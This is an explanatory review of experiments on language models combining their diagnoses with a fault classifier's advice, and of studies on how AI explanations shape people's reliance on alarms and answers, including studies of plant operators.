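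The repeated prompt is needed because a language model may change its answer for no apparent reason, even at settings meant to prevent this, and Kim could have mistaken such a change for the effect of advice. When the language model had been right and the classifier wrong, repeating the prompt never produced the classifier's wrong answer. With the advice, the models gave that answer 16.4 percentage points more often on average, so the advice caused the increase.

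| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the classifier's answer | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect selector | 92.8% |

The perfect selector is a hypothetical judge that always picks the right answer if either source has it, so it shows the most that combining the sources could gain. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) expresses this gain as the share of cases in which the best source is wrong, minus the share in which all sources are wrong. Here that is 16.7% − 7.2%, or about 9.4 points.

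The language models and the classifier used the same variables but made fairly different mistakes. Both were wrong in 76 of the 1,050 comparisons (seven models times 150 runs), compared with about 62 expected if their errors had been independent. A useful second opinion was therefore available, but the language models did not use it well. Their combined answers were 5.9 points less accurate than the classifier's (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0).

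### Missed corrections and harmful acceptances

Kim calls it a **missed correction** when the language model was wrong on its own, the classifier is right, and the final answer is still wrong. In a **harmful acceptance**, the language model was right on its own, the classifier is wrong, and the final answer is wrong.

| Who was right before the advice | Comparisons | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
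|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the classifier | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

The models missed 140 of 295 possible corrections (47%) and accepted harmful advice in 15 of 99 cases (15%). Compared with the classifier alone, the combination lost 149 correct answers and gained 87, a net loss of 62. When Klymenko's models chose causes themselves, they also corrected some of the detectors' errors but contradicted far more of the detectors' correct verdicts.

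Two rates describe how a decision-maker treats advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed them for people, who decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the advice was right. A low rate means under-reliance.
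- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right and the advice was wrong. A low rate means over-reliance.

Measures of reliance exclude cases where the advice matches the person's own answer, because these cases don't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, research on their validity across fields is still limited.

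Kim applied the two rates to language models, with the classifier as the adviser.

| Model | Correct alone | Correct with advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
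| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |

Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of the classifier's answers, right or wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5 rejected its advice both when it would have corrected an error and when it would have introduced one. The two models' final accuracy was almost the same, because Sonnet mostly copied the classifier, which was right 83.3% of the time, and Opus was equally accurate without it. Sonnet was the only model more accurate than the classifier, by one run out of 150.

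Neither Sonnet nor Opus was of much use as a second opinion. Sonnet almost always repeated the classifier's answer, so an operator who already had that answer would have learned little from Sonnet's. Opus produced its own answer, but access to the classifier's answer never improved it.

### Corrections that nobody could have recognised

Some of the missed corrections were probably unavoidable. Of the classifier's 25 errors, 14 were false alarms on normal runs and 10 were on one type of fault, very likely Fault 15, a sticking valve that researchers widely regard as undetectable. Opus was wrong in 25 runs, the same as the number of runs with Fault 15, and the classifier was right in 15 of those 25.

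These counts are consistent with a language model that recognised everything except Fault 15, and a classifier that found 15 of the 25 sticking valves but also raised a false alarm on 14 of the 25 normal runs. If so, the classifier was close to guessing between Fault 15 and normal operation, and Opus would have had no good basis for choosing which of these answers to accept. The perfect selector's 92.8% includes every lucky guess, so probably no real system could reach it.

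This cannot explain all 140 missed corrections. Qwen 3.8 alone rejected 38 correct answers, and at most 15 of those could have concerned Fault 15. In one run with Fault 1, a change in the ratio of two reactants, Qwen diagnosed Fault 6 all three times, even though the classifier had given it the right answer.

The prompt may have made matters worse. It presented the classifier's answer as a suggestion from an "external diagnostic advisor" and labelled it "not itself physical evidence", but left out how often the advisor was right. A person with the same information might also have trusted their own reading of the data too much.

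### What changed the result and what did not

Kim then told the models that they had two fallible sources and should choose the diagnosis better supported by the evidence, without automatically deferring to either source. In another version, he also showed them their own earlier answer.

| Version | Combined accuracy | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
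| Instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| The same, with the model's earlier answer | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

The instructions made the models less likely to accept advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Harmful acceptances disappeared, while missed corrections rose by half. Someone who measured only how often the models copied wrong advice would have judged the instructions a success. Replacing the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, left the gap almost unchanged at 5.7 points.

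More reasoning effort improved the language models' unaided accuracy more than their accuracy with advice. Kim tested a higher reasoning setting on four of the seven models, though Opus typically used no extra reasoning at that setting. Unaided accuracy rose by 5.2 points, while accuracy with advice rose by only 2.2, an increase small enough to be chance. With advice, the models still trailed the better single source by 4.2 points, compared with 6.3 before, although with four models neither gap is statistically clear. The models returned only a label, so the experiment did not test the effect of a long written comparison of the two sources.

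**Physical evidence suited to the task** made a clearer difference in tests on bearings. In a bearing, balls roll between an inner and an outer ring. If the outer ring is damaged, each passing ball strikes the damaged spot, causing vibration at a frequency engineers can calculate from the bearing's dimensions and speed. In one case this was 107.3 Hz.

Kim gave the models either general statistics about the vibration or a description that included this frequency, the fault it indicates, and the measured peak near it. In that case the peak was at 108.4 Hz and 23.5 times as strong as the background. Kim then told the models that an engineer who had inspected the equipment suspected a different fault.

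Among cases the models had diagnosed correctly from both descriptions, the engineer's wrong suspicion overturned 34% of the answers based on general statistics and 9.5% of those based on the physical description, after allowing for ordinary instability. Six of the seven models had fewer answers overturned with the physical description. When a model can match a peak to a particular fault, it has specific evidence against the engineer's suspicion.

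The benefit came from added information as well as better presentation. When Kim only regrouped the Tennessee Eastman measurements by part of the plant, the models did not become more resistant to wrong advice. On another set of bearings, physical evidence reduced the share of damaged bearings that the models called healthy from 48.3% to 0.6%, but it raised the share of healthy bearings that they called damaged from 26.1% to 87.5%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

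Kim mostly found too little trust in advice, but other experiments found too much. When Yang and colleagues falsified tool results, even models that could solve about nine in ten of the problems alone abandoned roughly half of their correct answers. The findings may differ because a tool's output looks more authoritative than an adviser's suggestion, but neither study establishes the reason. Engineers therefore have to measure both kinds of error in their own system.

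### Compare the combined system with its best part

Adding the classifier's answer raised the language models' accuracy by 12.8 points, but a plant that already had the classifier would have lost 5.9 points by putting a language model on top of it. A fair test compares the combination with the best single component on the same cases. Schemmer and colleagues apply the same standard to people, calling reliance on AI appropriate only if person and AI together do better than either would alone.

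Kim's bearing tests rarely met this standard. In the 22 comparisons with enough disagreement to be informative, the combination was clearly better than its best component once and clearly worse three times. The other 18 were inconclusive.

The best option depends on which kind of error matters most, and overall accuracy does not distinguish false alarms from missed faults. The classifier had the highest overall accuracy, but it called 56% of normal runs faulty. The language models called 4.6% of normal runs faulty on their own and 9.7% with the classifier's answer. A plant troubled mainly by false alarms might prefer the combination, provided it also counted the faults the combination missed.

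An operator could keep the classifier's answer every time, without merging it with the language model's, and use disagreements between the two to decide which diagnoses to check first against another instrument. This would lose none of the classifier's accuracy. In Kim's data, when a language model working alone agreed with the classifier, the classifier was right at least 88% of the time. When they disagreed, the classifier was right between 63% and 75% of the time, still far more often than the language model.

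## How explanations change people's judgement

When a detector and a language model disagree, an operator must decide what to do, usually after reading an explanation. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how explanations affect people's decisions, mostly with students and crowd workers (people paid online for short tasks). Explanations generally make people accept more of an AI's answers. They help people reject wrong answers mainly when people can check the reasons given.

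### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system, whereas reliance is an action, such as shutting down a pump because a detector raised an alarm. Operators may follow a detector they distrust because the site's procedures require it, or check a gauge even though they trust the detector.

More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. In the earlier example, 100 of a detector's 118 alarms were false. An explanation layer that persuaded operators to act on every alarm would raise both trust and reliance, but it would also send crews to 100 faults that did not exist. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the goal as calibration, meaning that people's trust should match what the system can do. The two reliance rates of Schemmer and colleagues apply the same idea to people's actions.

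Questionnaires about trust can miss changes in how carefully people read. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 crowd workers one AI judgement each about a moral situation, with a chain of reasoning that contained either no error or one planted error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented fact, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the chains that had none.

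Participants' trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the verdict (0.82), and higher trust went with fewer reported errors (−0.45). Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but didn't change their trust ratings. The test was hard because moral questions have no agreed answer, but the weakness with missing steps still matters for alarms, because a summary that leaves out a blocked line as a possible cause contains this kind of error.

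### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues measured whether people accepted an AI's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. They assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. Everyone judged whether each of the eight answers was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so they had to depend on what they read.

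One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58% | 60.4% |
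| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59% | 60.4% |

Because half of the answers were correct, precision (here the share of accepted answers that were correct) follows from the first two columns. If r is the share of correct answers accepted and w the share of wrong ones, then

precision = r / (r + w) and accuracy = (r + 1 − w) / 2.

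The second formula also gives w from the published recall and accuracy. It is about 53% with the answer alone, 54% with the trace, 57% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with both sides. These differ slightly from the published values in the table, but the pattern is the same.

### Do traces persuade without informing?

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

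The trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers practically unchanged. A text that merely persuaded people would raise both by about the same amount. The difference between the two acceptance rates, which shows how well people distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, was 6 points with the answer alone and 21 points with either the trace or two-sided arguments. Even the one-sided explanation, which comes closest to pure persuasion, increased the difference to 16 points.

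The results do support the narrower claim, more important for safety, that reading the trace did not help people reject wrong answers. They still accepted more than half of them.

The sample is also small. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, or more after accounting for each person judging eight problems. The 7-point drop in accepted errors with two-sided arguments could be due to chance, and the 15-point rise in accepted correct answers with the trace barely exceeds the 13-point margin.

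Which presentation is better depends on how often the advice is right. If the same rates applied to the detector with 18 real and 100 false alarms, operators shown traces would act on 54 false alarms and 13 or 14 real ones. Operators shown two-sided arguments would act on 47 false alarms and 12 real ones. The two-sided arguments would prevent seven wasted call-outs, but operators would ignore about one more real fault.

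Participants also rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces. A different model had written the one-sided explanations without access to the original reasoning, so operators' ratings of helpfulness are a poor way to find out whether an explanation is faithful.

When people found a trace helpful, they judged 87% of the answers correct, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged only 36% of the answers correct, and 67% of their judgements were right. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning. Rewriting such a trace as smooth prose could remove that warning.

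### Earlier evidence and a larger experiment

Before 2020, many studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the people who used it. In one, people identifying fake hotel reviews were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation.

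Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

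People and the AI together did better than either did alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve the results. For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

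Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and relied on it less.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with modern language models. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. The researchers varied whether the assistant's answer was right, whether it gave an explanation, and whether it provided three clickable sources.

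| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average time when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 min |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 min |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 min |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 min |

Wrong answers were often more popular than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid much of the drop in accepted wrong answers.

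People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations were contradictory (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. An explanation can therefore expose an error if it contains a contradiction that readers can recognise without special knowledge.

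### Reasons that readers can check

In some experiments, explanations helped a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues split 80 university students into four groups of 20 and gave each student ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. Six of the answers were right and four were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers followed | AI errors corrected | Students' accuracy |
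|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the language model's explanation followed more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its errors, as a useful explanation should help them do. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

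The same kind of help did not work for visual puzzles in which students find the missing panel of a pattern. In a study with 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without an AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups that saw an AI's answer. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities made no significant difference. Students who read the language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of the four groups, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

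Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. A reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the text of the question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The two studies also used different AI models and explanations, so we cannot isolate the cause by comparing them.

A small study in *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found a benefit. The researchers gave 20 volunteers a network of recorded ratings and asked how much one member of an online community would trust another. Each volunteer answered 12 questions both with and without a language model's reasoning, from which the researchers had removed the final answer. The reasoning raised accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%.

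Volunteers could check each step by following links in the network, and they had to reach the final answer themselves. But each question appeared twice, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. The averages also combine results from sound and faulty reasoning, so they don't show whether the volunteers followed the model when it was wrong.

In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning traces, readers of plain traces correctly judged 17 of 18 answers. Easy checking may also explain this result, because the questions had clear answers that people could verify, whereas Palod and colleagues had deliberately made checking difficult.

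An explanation of an alarm often contains one claim that operators can check on the trend display and another, about the cause, that they cannot. If participants in an experiment read both claims in one paragraph and report only whether they accept the alarm, the results cannot show which claim persuaded them.

### Reducing over-reliance, and what it costs

Readers' preferences are a poor guide to which format of explanation works best. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six ways of setting out a model's reasoning on 50 participants. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found planted errors more easily in a simple sequence of steps. The preferred formats also led participants to report errors in correct reasoning more often, and to show high trust combined with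 little willingness to verify.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides measures against over-reliance into two groups. Some make people weigh the evidence themselves, while others help them understand the AI and how reliable it is.

**Arguments on both sides** belong to the first group. In the exam study, people accepted wrong answers least often with these arguments, but they also accepted fewer correct answers than with the trace. The arguments take longer to read, since each side could run to 250 words. The case against an answer may also contain no evidence of an error. In one example, the answer to an integral was correct, and the arguments against it only listed slips that someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong.

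Bansal and colleagues tried a version that explained the second most likely answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but they still had to find the right answers themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

For an alarm, the opposing argument should name a specific alternative, such as a blocked line instead of a drifted transmitter, and a way to test it. General reasons why alarms can be wrong apply equally to every alarm.

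**Deciding before seeing the AI's advice** prevents people from simply adopting it. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance and sometimes improved the combined performance of person and AI. However, people may then defend their first answer against good advice.

In another study, Cohen and colleagues asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles, then showed them the AI's answer and then an explanation. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation therefore made the students more confident but not more accurate. Prose had a similar effect on the language-model judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study.

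For each extra point of initial confidence, the odds that a student would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. That helps when the student is right and the AI is wrong, but harms when the reverse is true. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it does not show how much deciding first changed the outcome. In a plant, deciding first also takes time, and operators need enough data on their displays to form their own view.

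Visible sources have the best support in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but they also slowed people down. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, sources increased the average time by half a minute, from 0.89 minutes. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. People were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 49.2% when they did not. Some of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click.

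Showing the relevant passage directly means people don't have to click to see it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as well. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied on the AI too much and made more mistakes.

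An explanation layer could do the same by showing a short trend of the relevant readings next to each claim. Operators could then see when a claim misstates the data, but not when the readings are wrong because a thermometer has drifted.

**Disclosing limitations** belongs to the second group of measures. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in Britain to each assess 15 AI results about possible skin cancer. Some participants first learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the result, even though the skin was the same. This was the only introduction that reliably brought participants' judgements of individual cases closer to the AI's actual performance, but it did not do so for their general trust in the system.

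### From students and crowd workers to trained staff

Operators may not need explanations for familiar faults. In the exam study, participants said before each problem whether they knew how to solve it. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, people who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw a trace and 62% for those who saw two-sided arguments. Among those who could not solve the problem, people who saw only the answer did worst, at 47%, compared with 59% with a trace and 57% with two-sided arguments. The first group was probably small, because the researchers had looked for people without expertise. The pattern still suggests that engineers should test explanations separately on routine and unfamiliar faults.

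Expertise may also make people more critical of fluent prose. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 20 people to compare a language model's explanations with fixed templates. Laypeople rated the language model's text as more factually correct than the templates, while experts rated it as less correct. But the experts specialised in AI, not in the loans and diabetes risks that the texts discussed, and their agreement about which texts were correct was barely better than chance (0.018 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

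An operator also uses the same system for months, whereas most study participants see the AI for less than an hour. Experience could correct too much or too little trust, but in the skin-cancer study, people's judgements did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who learned after each one whether the AI had been right. They used a slider to report how accurate they expected the AI to be in future, and in 67.3% of cases they left their answer unchanged. Some may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider. When the answers did change, they generally moved in the direction of the evidence. Operators may get even less feedback, because nobody investigates every alarm.

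These effects are unlikely to be the same size in a plant. In the experiments with exam and LSAT questions, the AI was wrong in 35% to 50% of cases, and participants lost at most a small payment for a mistake. Plant operators may dismiss a good explanation because they expect nearly every alarm to be false, or act on a poor one because they fear an explosion.

People's tendency to accept more answers when they come with an explanation is more likely to carry over to plant operators, since it appeared with several kinds of task and explanation. Training may weaken this tendency, but engineers cannot assume that it does. They can test this by showing their own staff a mix of correct and incorrect alarms, with and without explanations, and counting how many correct and how many incorrect alarms staff accept in each case.

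## What is known about operators at work

Few researchers have studied how operators use AI that explains its output, and most of them collected opinions instead of measuring decisions. Most experiments on explanations used students and crowd workers who judged one problem at a time, whereas a control-room operator may have dozens of alarms on the screen and a reactor close to shutting down.

### A shift in the control room

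*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes the work at Boxberg, a coal-fired power station in Germany. Four or five operators watch one 900-megawatt unit around the clock, in shifts of 8 to 12 hours. On what they call a good shift, almost nothing happens. When something goes wrong, they may have to compare hundreds of signals spread over several screens, and how well they do this depends heavily on their experience and how alert they are.

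Operators also have evidence that is not on the screens. Field operators inspect the equipment in person and can hear, for example, that an engine is running strangely.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recreated the pressure of a difficult shift in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, the reactor's cooling water failed and set off an alarm flood, more alarms than a person can work through. The operator had to keep the plant running for the 18 minutes a field operator would need to repair the cooling.

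The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One group of 23 had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and another had these plus an AI decision-support system. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of the AI support as a whole but can't isolate the effect of any explanation.

### Conditions that could change reliance

Each feature of the job could plausibly make operators rely on a written explanation more or less. The reasons in this table are conjecture.

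| Condition | Why operators might rely on the text more | Why they might rely on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Many alarms | A named cause saves them from working through the list | Frequent false alarms make every explanation look doubtful |
| Little time | They cannot check it | They cannot read it |
| Knowledge of the plant | A story in familiar terms sounds right | They recognise causes that are physically impossible |
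| Other instruments | One matching gauge seems to confirm the whole text | They can go by the gauge instead |
| Responsibility | A written reason helps to justify a decision afterwards | A costly mistake makes them want their own evidence |

Researchers have measured the effects of time pressure and expertise, though mainly in other occupations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts working with a software agent found its explanations useful in retrospect but seldom asked for them, mainly because they felt short of time. They asked most often when the agent disagreed with their own first decision. If operators behave the same way, they will mostly skip long reasoning traces during an upset and explanations of alarms they already believe.

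Explanations also take time to read. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations slowed decisions and made their timing more variable, but did not make them more accurate on average. The explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

Expertise seems to protect people from bad explanations in at least one field. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a test in which people diagnosed skin diseases with AI help. Non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead clinicians. But clinicians could check the advice against a picture of the skin, while an operator with a drifting thermometer sees only the false reading.

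*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* compared working controllers with students. The students expected AI to affect their work more and were more willing to use it. These findings describe attitudes, so they don't show which group would handle wrong advice better.

There is even less evidence about alarm load, other instruments and responsibility. The Boxberg operators agreed that AI should only alert them and never intervene by itself, because they want to judge the situation before anyone acts. That is a clear view about responsibility, but it doesn't show how closely they would read an explanation during a night shift.

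### Copper and pulp operators predict a forecast

The European research project EXPLAIN took a prototype to a copper mine and a pulp mill in Sweden. Eight operators from the mine and six from the mill took part. The prototype used a neural network to forecast copper recovery at the mine and, at the mill, the Kappa number, a measure of how far the pulping has gone. It did not detect faults.

The operators saw four displays:

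- a graph of the forecast
- the range of past errors, as a guide to the forecast's precision
- a matrix of feature attributions
- the history of any sensor they selected, with the moments that the model weighted most

To evaluate these displays, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, had operators think aloud while comparing them, answer interview questions, and fill in a short satisfaction questionnaire. The researchers also covered a forecast with a piece of paper and asked operators to predict it from the rest of the screen. An operator who understands why the model produces its forecasts should be able to do this.

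Only four operators, two at each site, used the explanations to make their prediction. The others worked out where the process was heading from the sensors they normally watch. (The paper reports these results as two of seven at the mill and two of six at the mine, which does not match the number of participants.) All eight mine operators had trouble finding what they needed because the prototype left out sensors they normally use.

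The covered forecast is a weaker test of whether operators understand the model than it seems. If the model forecasts well, an operator can predict its output by predicting the process correctly and ignoring the model. Understanding the model and understanding the plant lead to different answers only when the forecast is wrong, so Brorsson and colleagues recommend using a balance of right and wrong forecasts in future.

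Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report the interviews from the same sessions and conclude that feature attribution alone was not enough. It helped operators decide which sensors to look at first, but most didn't understand the matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor was a cause. Some at the mill therefore wondered why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, although a past value predicts the next one well without causing it.

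Other misunderstandings could matter more in practice. Most participants thought the model adjusted its important inputs by itself to improve the results, and a few thought it could change the process directly. An operator who believes this may wait for the system to act. Some also mistook the range of past errors for the limits the process should stay within. Even after the researchers corrected them, participants generally did not use this range to judge the forecast. Showing a detector's error rate next to its alarm may therefore achieve little without training.

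Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators trust explanations more when the explanations feature the variables operators consider essential, even if the model weighs other variables. This may well describe what people like, but it is risky as a design rule, because it would produce explanations that are unfaithful to the model's decision and would hide the cases where the model relies on the wrong signal.

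The prototype used no language-model text, and the researchers did not deliberately include wrong forecasts. The operators predicted a model's output but made no decisions about the plant. For safety reasons, they did this in a separate room, away from their alarms and colleagues.

### Power-plant operators rate a dashboard

The Boxberg study is closer to an alarm system. Researchers from the engineering company ABB and the plant's owner, LEAG, built a dashboard for a detector trained on the plant's normal data. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings, and its anomaly score rises when it reproduces the current readings badly. The dashboard explained each anomaly in several ways:

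| Explanation | What the operator saw |
|---|---|
| Similar cases | Earlier anomalies with a similar pattern of errors |
| Feature attribution | A ring chart of each sensor's share of the anomaly |
| Actual and normal trend | The sensor's reading beside the network's reconstruction |
| Context | Alarms that occurred at the same time, with their messages |
| Text summary | A short paragraph, added after the evaluation |

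In September 2023, the researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators at a training centre, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees to people with decades of experience. They rated each element from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

All five gave the ring chart the highest rating because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most gave the comparison of trends the same rating. The control system can provide similar information, but only after many manual steps. The five also valued the list of related alarms, which surprised the researchers because the alarms were already on other screens. Having them in one place would save time in an emergency.

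Feature attribution did much better at Boxberg than in the EXPLAIN sessions in Sweden. One likely reason is that attribution can more easily show where to look than why the model expects what it does. The Boxberg operators also only rated how helpful the chart seemed, while the Swedish operators had to use the explanations for a task. Because of smearing, a chart that operators rate highly may still point to the wrong sensor.

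The operators were more worried about giving feedback. They could mark an anomaly as false so that engineers could retrain the detector, but they feared that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything and that the detector would then stop reporting real anomalies. This is a practical objection to measuring a detector's accuracy by how often operators agree with it.

The text summary came from a fixed template, not a language model. For example, it described any anomaly score above the 75th percentile as "very high". The researchers added the summary in response to suggestions from the interviews, so none of the five operators had rated it. The dashboard was supposed to help people tell true anomalies from false ones, but the researchers did not test whether it did.

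In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) measured the decisions of three operators of an industrial press. They handled the same four simulated faults with warnings alone and with warnings that included explanations. Apak reports steadier trust and better situational awareness with explanations, but gives no figures for accuracy or response time.

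### Diagnosing faults with an unreliable assistant

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, and the agent explained its recommendations in only one of them.

Performance, measured by the number of correct diagnoses and the time they took, was better with explanations. Trust, confidence and awareness of the situation were also higher. The agent's accuracy significantly affected performance, mental workload and confidence, but not trust.

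The improvement in performance is the best evidence so far that explanations can help people diagnose faults. It is consistent with an older review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, which found signs that people perform better, without extra workload, when a system gives reasons for its proposals. But better average performance doesn't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong recommendations. The trust result suggests that people's trust was poorly calibrated, although with only ten people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

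*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with simulated spacecraft faults, compared brief and detailed explanations from an assistant called Daphne. The brief ones gave a likelihood in words, and the detailed ones gave a number and a justification. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and detailed explanations helped most in those cases. This is encouraging for alarms with several possible causes, where operators most need help.

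Both experiments measured decisions, but neither specifically tested language-model text, and the results may not carry over to experienced staff. The podcast network TWiT's (2025) outline of an interview with Daniel Selva, one of the researchers, lists big benefits from Daphne in the laboratory and mixed results with experienced crews among the topics.

### Managers with a chatbot or a dashboard

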